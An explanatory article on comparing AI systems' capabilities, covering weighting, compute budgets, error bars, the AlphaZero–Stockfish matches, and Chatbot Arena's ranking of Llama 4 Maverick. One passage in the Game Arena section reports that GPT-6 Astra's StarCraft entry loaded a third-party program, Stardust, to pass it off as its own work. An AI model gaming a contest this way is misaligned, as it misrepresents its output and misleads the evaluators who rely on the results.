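# How capability comparisons between AI systems are made, and when they can be trusted

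## What it means for one AI system to be more capable than another

A capability comparison is a judgement that one artificial intelligence (AI) system can do more than another, or can do the same things better. Companies make these comparisons when they announce products, buyers make them when they choose between products, and governments rely on them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, as indicators of a model's systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*. Developers of models classified as posing such risk have to meet considerably more obligations. Evaluators also have systems play games against each other, collect votes from people who read two answers side by side, estimate how long a task a system can complete, and combine many separate tests into indices.

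These methods can rank the same systems differently. Some of the differences come from measurement error, but some would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because "more capable" has no single meaning until someone specifies the tasks, conditions and resources.

### Capability, performance and the system under test

A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, such as a time limit, a set of tools and a number of attempts, whereas its performance is what it did in one test. Evaluators observe only performance, so they have to infer capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. One failed item is weak evidence of a missing capability, because the model may have answered wrongly by chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the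 scoring software may have misread the reply.

The further a claim about an AI system goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score of 75%. Little more evidence is needed to claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs far more support, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about either. The same applies to comparisons. If system A solves more of these 20 problems than system B, that result gives some support to the broader claim that A is better at mathematics, but does not establish it.

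Every test score belongs to a system, which is a model together with everything it runs with: harness, tools, settings and computing power (compute). The model is the trained network, a large set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it the task, gives it tools and manages its memory. The same model can earn quite different scores in two harnesses. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers, can also change the score. Scores support a claim about the models alone only if the evaluator kept the rest of each system the same, or put equal work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools or further training.

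### Why the order is only partial

Suppose that an evaluator has perfect knowledge of how three systems do on coding and on law. The figures here are invented.

| System | Coding | Law | Total with equal weights | Total with 80% on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71 |
| C | 65 | 58 | 61.5 | 63.6 |

A and B are each better than C in both subjects, so no choice of weights can put C first. The ranking of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 2.5 points. With 80% of the weight on coding, A leads by 5, and the two tie when coding carries 60%. A software company and a law firm could therefore both be right to choose different systems from this table.

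One AI system is strictly more capable than another only if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this relation a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked. Real systems seldom meet the condition when compared task by task, since the system that is weaker on average usually solves something the stronger one misses. Every overall ranking therefore depends on a decision about how much weight to give each task. Evaluators make this decision when they average ten benchmarks, or when they choose the statistical model behind a single-scale index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

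### Resources and budget curves

The table left out what each system spent. Most systems do better with more compute, more time or more attempts, so a single score is one point on a curve. Take two other invented systems, D and E, and plot their scores on one benchmark against the money spent per task:

| Budget per task | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
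| System E | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |

Which of two AI systems scores higher can depend on the budget each is given. Suppose system D's score rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in budget, system E's rises by 15, and the two scores are equal at $10. D is then the better system below $10, and E is the better system above it. An evaluator who tests both only at $1 will report a ten-point lead for D, and one who tests both only at $100 will report a ten-point lead for E. If the evaluator gives D $100 and E $1, D will lead by 20 points, mostly because of its larger budget.

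Real systems can differ greatly in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000. A ranking by accuracy would put such systems side by side, even though a buyer with a fixed budget might be able to run only one of them.

### Three theoretical definitions

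Several researchers have tried to define machine intelligence in a way that would settle the questions of weights and resources in principle. Three of these definitions each treat resources differently.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is a weighted sum over all environments μ in a set E:

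Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
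- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts for 1/1,024 as much as one with a 10-bit description.

The formula turns the partial order into a complete one by fixing the weights. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low value because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward ranks above it. The formula ignores computing resources. Legg and Hutter call adding them to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", and argue that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. The measure therefore treats one system at the two budgets on the budget chart as two agents. Agents that learn quickly from experience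 still score higher, because slow learners miss out on reward.

No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable and warn that a practical test does not follow easily from it. The weights are also disputable. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of two agents can reverse when the reference machine changes, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects that justification.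 Without that justification, the weights are one choice among many, as they were for coding and law.

In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that the system would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The smaller this fraction, the harder it would be to do as well by chance. Optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so 20 bits correspond to a fraction of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence divides by resources because, as Tim Tyler objected in the comments, the "best" algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search if resource use were ignored.

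Shane Legg, co-author of the universal measure, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He argued that a target's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to reach if the space has a helpful structure. A search can easily find a tiny target by following a smooth slope, while a larger target with no such slope can be practically out of reach. A commenter on a later post gave the extreme example of a string of 10 million bits that alternates perfectly between 0 and 1. Only two such strings exist, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code will do it. Writing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song counts as less optimization but is much harder.

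In that later post, on an *economic definition of intelligence*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits using a trillion operations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Their ratios of bits to operations are identical, but he saw no reason to call the two equally well designed. (An 80-bit target is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, so blind search would take about a trillion times as much work to hit it.) He thought he might have to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources. As with the budget chart, this ordering doesn't rank two systems whose curves cross.

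In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. By this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks unknown in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data. A system that plays excellent chess after a hundred games would rank above an equally strong one that needed a hundred million, if both started with the same knowledge.

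Generalization difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can turn the shortest perfect solution to the training examples into one that does well enough on the test. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The ratio is 0 if the training solution already suffices and approaches 1 if it is of almost no help. Both lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so the exact value can't be computed, for the same reason as Υ. The priors and experience of a commercial language model are also hard to establish, because outsiders seldom know what was in its training data. Chollet acknowledges that the value placed on each task is subjective, and he does not present his definition as the only correct one. A benchmark built on the idea must also use particular puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before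 capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

An evaluator who accepts any of the three definitions still has to choose a finite set of tasks and run the systems on it.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators treat a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. If each question is scored right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share answered correctly and n is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends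 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 76.5% to 83.5%.

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 2.5 points in this case. A 2-point lead would be smaller than that standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely when both take the same tasks, because the tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which is ahead. Suppose that model A solves 410 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 400. Both solve 390, only A solves another 20, and only B solves another 10. If each task scores +1 when only A solves it, −1 when only B does, and 0 otherwise, the average is 10/500, a 2-point lead for A. The variance is 30/500 − 0.02², or 0.0596, and the standard error is √(0.0596/500),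 about 1.1 points. Pairing cuts the standard error by more than half without adding tasks, but the 95% interval, from −0.1 to +4.1 points, still just includes zero. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points, and A's lead would be statistically significant by the usual test.

Pairing helps more when the two models' results are more alike. If A had solved 60 tasks that B failed, and B had solved 50 that A failed, A's lead would still be 2 points, but its standard error would be 2.1 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a leaderboard cannot in general give each model one error bar and let readers compare any two, because the uncertainty in the difference depends on which two models are compared.

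These formulas assume that the questions are independent, and when they aren't, the error bars can be too small. Many tests contain groups of related questions, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the groups were taken into account. Models also produce their answers partly by chance, and the ordinary standard error already includes that noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question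 halve the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

Few researchers who publish benchmarks take these precautions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded how each benchmark worked, and found that 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, which led the review, Bean and colleagues conclude that many "wins" could be simply due to chance. The review does not show how many were, and a large lead on a long test may be reliable without a formal calculation. The review also does not cover the reports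 in which companies announce new models. The coding involved judgement, and where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A small standard error does not show that a benchmark tests the right tasks. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because contestants can't use calculators, the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would reduce the standard error without fixing this problem.

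## AlphaZero against Stockfish: head-to-head play and unequal hardware

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, an open-source chess program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. One of Stockfish's developers objected that DeepMind had set Stockfish up badly, and a year later DeepMind published results from a longer match under different conditions.

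The Stockfish of that time examined about 70 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that human experts had built and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 a second, using a neural network to estimate the likely result from each position and to pick out the moves worth examining. The network learned from games AlphaZero played against itself, starting with random moves and no chess knowledge except the rules.

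### From a match score to a rating difference

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are numbers computed from wins, draws and losses. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. To turn a match result into a rating difference D, solve the formula for the difference, with S as the share of the points that A took:

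D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws were worth 64 points out of 100, so S is 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by 0.36 gives 1.78, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.25, and the lead is 100 Elo points. (DeepMind's 2017 paper prints the formula with the constant e in place of 10, which would turn the same score into 230 points. The usual scale has 10.)

A player who won 64 games and lost 36 would also lead by 100 points, so the lead doesn't show how often the weaker side wins. It also combines different results for each colour. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 with white, a lead of 191 points, but won 3 and drew 47 with black, a lead of 21.

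### The objections to the first match

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match in which AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 each had one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Stockfish ran on 64 threads of ordinary central processing units (CPUs), with 1 GB of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already examined.

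Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed a statement from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the result "not particularly meaningful". His complaints were specific:

- Stockfish's developers had put much work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless.
- The version was a year old.
- It ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested.
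- The hash table was much too small for that many threads.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

Critics also objected that Stockfish played without an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. Larry Kaufman, who advised the makers of the rival program Komodo, told Klein in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training, so the match would have been fairer if Stockfish had had one too. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared the match to a Google supercomputer playing a laptop, but this confuses training with play. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games but four during the match, and Stockfish's 64 threads were well beyond a laptop of the time.

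The match results can't show how much each handicap weakened Stockfish. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a July 2021 post about one enthusiast's experiments, estimates that hash size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few Elo points and that opening books have a small effect. Those estimates make it doubtful that either handicap alone explains a 100-point lead. However, the experiments used fast games and default settings, so the estimates may not apply to 64 threads sharing 1 GB of hash for a minute per move.

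### The rematch

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, was published in *Science* in December 2018 and reported a new match of 1,000 games, played under conditions close to those of the TCEC championship. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish now had a larger memory of 32 GB and could look up solved endgames in stored tables.

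| | December 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs, 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 CPU threads | 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Time for each side | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Opening book | None | None in the main match |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
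| AlphaZero's lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

The smaller lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 68 to 134 Elo points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, but AlphaZero still won. The whole difference can't be attributed to Stockfish's better settings, because DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero and both programs had far more time. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. In the second match, AlphaZero won 96% of the 161 games that had a winner, yet its lead was only 52 points.

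The new time control let Stockfish manage its own clock, and the larger hash table and tested configuration dealt with Romstad's other complaints about settings. Two additional matches addressed the complaints about the old version and the missing book. AlphaZero beat the newest development version of Stockfish, dated 13 January 2018, and a variant with a strong opening book. In the match against the variant with the book, DeepMind added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeated games. AlphaZero lost some extra games as a result but still won clearly.

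DeepMind also ran matches at time odds, in which Stockfish kept its full time and AlphaZero received a fraction of it. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long. These matches partly answer the hardware objection, because cutting a program's time to a tenth is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. A critic who thinks the TPUs gave AlphaZero a fivefold advantage should therefore still accept that it was stronger, though one who thinks the advantage was fiftyfold need not.

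### What equal resources could mean

Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware its developers had designed it for. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network was a poor fit for CPUs. When programs need different hardware, there are several ways to make a match equal, and they can favour different sides.

Both matches gave the programs equal time, but a faster machine does more computation in a minute. A buyer would want to compare the programs on hardware that costs the same. Romstad pointed out that nobody could buy AlphaZero's chips in 2017, so they had no market price. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's blog post on the rematch (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes a first-generation TPU as roughly similar in speed to an NVIDIA Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. The price of four such cards would give a rough figure for AlphaZero's hardware, though it would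 change with the market. Giving both programs equal energy avoids the question of price, and a tester could measure energy use by metering both machines during play. This comparison would favour the program with the more efficient chips.

Comparing the two systems by operations performed gives different results depending on which operation is counted. In the rematch, Stockfish examined 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero 60,000, so by that count Stockfish had a thousandfold advantage. But AlphaZero ran a large neural network for each position, while Stockfish applied a quick formula. Counting arithmetic steps would better reflect the work done, but it would treat a simple multiplication on a TPU as equal to a step in Stockfish's branching search.

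Another option is to run both programs on the same CPU. Volunteers had built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to reproduce AlphaZero's success. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the enthusiast who ran the Stockfish experiments reports that Leela would reach about 3,000 Elo on a Pentium processor from the 1990s, and that Stockfish 8 needs about half as much compute for the same strength. Stockfish is therefore ahead under these conditions, the reverse of the result in DeepMind's matches, much as the order reversed for the two systems with crossing budget curves. The figure applies to Leela on very slow machines and is weak evidence of how AlphaZero would do on a large modern CPU. Chess programs also did not continue to need special chips to use neural networks. Stockfish's developers added a lightweight network to evaluate positions in 2020, and *Estimating Idea Production*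 (2024) found a sudden jump in the program's efficiency at that point.

None of these measures includes the effort of developing each program. AlphaZero's self-play took nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 45,000 TPU-hours, and Romstad thought it highly misleading to describe this as a few hours of learning. Stockfish's strength came from years of human tuning and from tests on a distributed network of computers, and there is no obvious unit for comparing the two kinds of effort.

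### Comparing at equal strength

A tester can fix the strength and measure how much compute each program needs, instead of fixing the resources and measuring strength. DeepMind's time-odds matches suggest that, on the machines in the rematch, AlphaZero would have equalled Stockfish with roughly a thirtieth to a tenth of Stockfish's time.

Head-to-head play gives a cleaner comparison when both programs run on the same kind of hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match the new one. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 Elo points of the gap. The author concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress and better software the rest. All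 the games took 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

The reverse experiment measures how little hardware a modern program needs. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports 10,000 simulated matches in which slowed-down copies of Stockfish 8 played each other and older programs. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 Elo, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at a speed possible on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The paper estimates that better software reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The simulation kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for such an old machine. The compute estimates could also be wrong by 20% or more, but an error of that size would hardly affect such a large factor.

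It is tempting to skip these experiments and convert Elo points directly into compute. Published conversion rates vary:

- The Deep Blue team expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, which is 60 per doubling.
- *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found 242 points per tenfold increase across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, or 73 per doubling. Programs also improved in other ways over those years, so some of that gain may be due to better software.
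- *Estimating Idea Production* uses a rule for Stockfish that implies 99 points per doubling.

At these rates, AlphaZero's 52-point lead would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 1.8 times the compute. The time-odds matches give a factor of between 10 and 30. If cutting AlphaZero's time by that factor erased its whole lead, each halving lowered its rating by only about 11 to 16 points. Extra compute seems to add little to the rating of programs this strong, which already draw most of their games, so a small Elo lead can correspond to a large difference in compute.

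### What games settle and what they leave open

Games have some advantages as tests. The rules determine who won, so no human judge or answer key is needed. An opponent can find and exploit weaknesses that the designers of a fixed test didn't think of. Games also get harder as the players improve, so saturation is less of a problem, although frequent draws can make strong players hard to rank.

A rating, however, only has meaning within the group of players that produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that 1,800 Elo on a ladder of chess programs is not the same as 1,800 among human players. The gap between two programs can also change depending on which others are rated with them. Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests between versions, but by 379 on a public list that includes many other programs.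 The factor of 32 in compute avoids this problem because it comes from direct play between the two versions. Hardware can also distort a rating list, so the Swedish Chess Computer Association runs its games on standard machines, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains. Leaderboards of human preferences use similar ratings, with votes in place of game results.

Elo ratings also assume that a single number can describe each player's strength. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A, as can happen when each player's style exploits another's weakness. The first two results each imply a lead of about 70 points, so A should lead C by about 141 points and score 69% against it, but A actually scores 40%. If all three play equally often, they receive equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing.

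The choice of opponents can then decide the ranking. If we add a fourth player that plays exactly like B, A averages 53% against the other three, B averages 50% and C averages 47%. A has moved into first place without playing any better. The cycle is visible in a table of results for every pair, but not in a list of ratings.

Strength in one game also may not carry over to another task. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The same training method worked for all three, but the copy that beat Stockfish had learned only chess.

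### Language models in game tournaments

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledges that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model at chess, but Stockfish, like Deep Blue, can do nothing else.

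Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the eight-model knockout exhibition that opened Game Arena. A knockout is a poor basis for a ranking because one unlucky match eliminates a player, so Kaggle bases its leaderboard on games between every pair of models. Google had announced more than a hundred games per pair, but the organizers later gave the number as 40 or more. With 40 games and few draws, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, or about 110 Elo points, although each model's overall rating is based on many more games. The models received the board as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, so a result can depend on how well a model keeps track of the pieces as well as how well it plans.

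*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings on 2 February 2026. They also led in Werewolf, a conversation game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. Doing well at two such different games is some evidence of broader ability. However, Google made both models and helped create the contest. It has published the harnesses, so outsiders can check whether they favour its models. The Werewolf table lists each model's average cost per game, so readers can compare models at similar prices.

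A StarCraft tournament in autumn 2026 showed how hard it can be to control what each side uses. Each language model had an hour to write a program to play the strategy game against the others' programs. Channel 24's *GPT-6 Astra от OpenAI заставили играть в видеоигру*, citing the games site Kotaku, reports that GPT-6 Astra's program struggled for much of the day and then loaded Stardust, a strong StarCraft program that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020. Spectators noticed, and the organizer restored the earlier version of the code. Any win with Stardust would have reflected Nielsen's programming as well as GPT-6 Astra's.

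## Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena: ranking by human votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. The research organization LMSYS ran it in its early years, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs it now. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the site's ranking. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the site's operators tested it a few days later.

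### From votes to ratings

Visitors supply the questions as well as the verdicts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, and Arena's *FAQ* describe the procedure:

1. A visitor types any prompt.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
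4. The site reveals the two names. Votes that visitors cast after learning the names don't count.

The operators then compute ratings from all the votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of their method, use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. Each language model has a coefficient ξ, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

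P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer searches for the coefficients that make the actual votes as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −ln(p) over all votes, where p is the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice. A result predicted at 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one predicted at 10% adds 2.30, so upsets strongly affect the fit. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The operators also give less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that those pairs don't dominate the fit.

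Multiplying the coefficients by 400/ln 10, or about 174, turns this formula into the Elo formula used in chess. If A wins 55% of its votes against B and neither meets anyone else, their best-fit coefficients differ by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, which is 35 Elo points. Elo's original method adjusts the ratings after each game, so the order of the games matters, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together and assumes that each model's strength is constant. The site began with Elo's method and switched because, according to Chiang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry coefficients are better for statistical estimation.

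### The two Mavericks

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, said that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1,417. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first wrote that Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction because he had missed that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released.

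Chatbot Arena's operators responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They explained that the ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. They wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to update their rules.

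The Decoder (2025) found the released version in 32nd place on 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that the operators decided to score only this version from then on. Meta had advertised the released model with a different version's rating.

The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in strength because, as The Decoder noted, models' scores often differed only slightly. Tests with known answers also placed the released model well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index of many benchmarks, out of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time of the model's release.

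### Private variants and the selection effect

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Their data covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to the operators about how rarely the site showed them.

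The paper "The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. It also counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts came from 5,800 comparisons collected on the site between January and March 2025. A company could see the scores of its private variants and publish only the model it preferred.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look too strong, even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 variants had a true rating of 1,400 and the votes measured each with a standard error of 10 points. The measured ratings would follow a bell curve centred on 1,400. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the centre, so the highest-scoring variant would have a measured rating of about 1,420.

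| Equally good variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in points | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

New votes shrink this excess. If the winner collects as many new votes as it already had and its rating uses both sets, the expected excess falls from 20 points to 10. With nine times as many new votes as old ones, it falls to 2. Real variants also differ in strength, so the one with the highest score is likely to be better at winning votes, and that part of its advantage remains however many votes come in.

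Singh and colleagues simulated such a selection but report two different results. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Sampling error of 10 points is too small to produce either gain. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

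The researchers also tried the method on the site itself. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and the site knows how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

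### Training on the voters' prompts

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send to that model. Providers whose models run elsewhere could request only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Models from Google and OpenAI also appeared more often: a single one took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

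To estimate how much the site's data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
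|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. The model got better at the kind of prompt that visitors send and showed no sign of a broader gain, though a single multiple-choice test would miss many kinds of improvement. Visitors also sent 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January.

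### The operators' reply

Arena disputed most of these findings in a published response:

- *Secrecy.* Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it also promised to state explicitly in future that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier text had not made this clear.
- *Favouritism.* Any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and large laboratories submit more because they build more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, counting vision models. The reply doesn't establish whether smaller laboratories knew that they could do the same.
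- *The 100-point gain.* The researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The bell-curve calculation gives a similar figure: 3,000 votes without ties imply a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would look about 14 points too strong.
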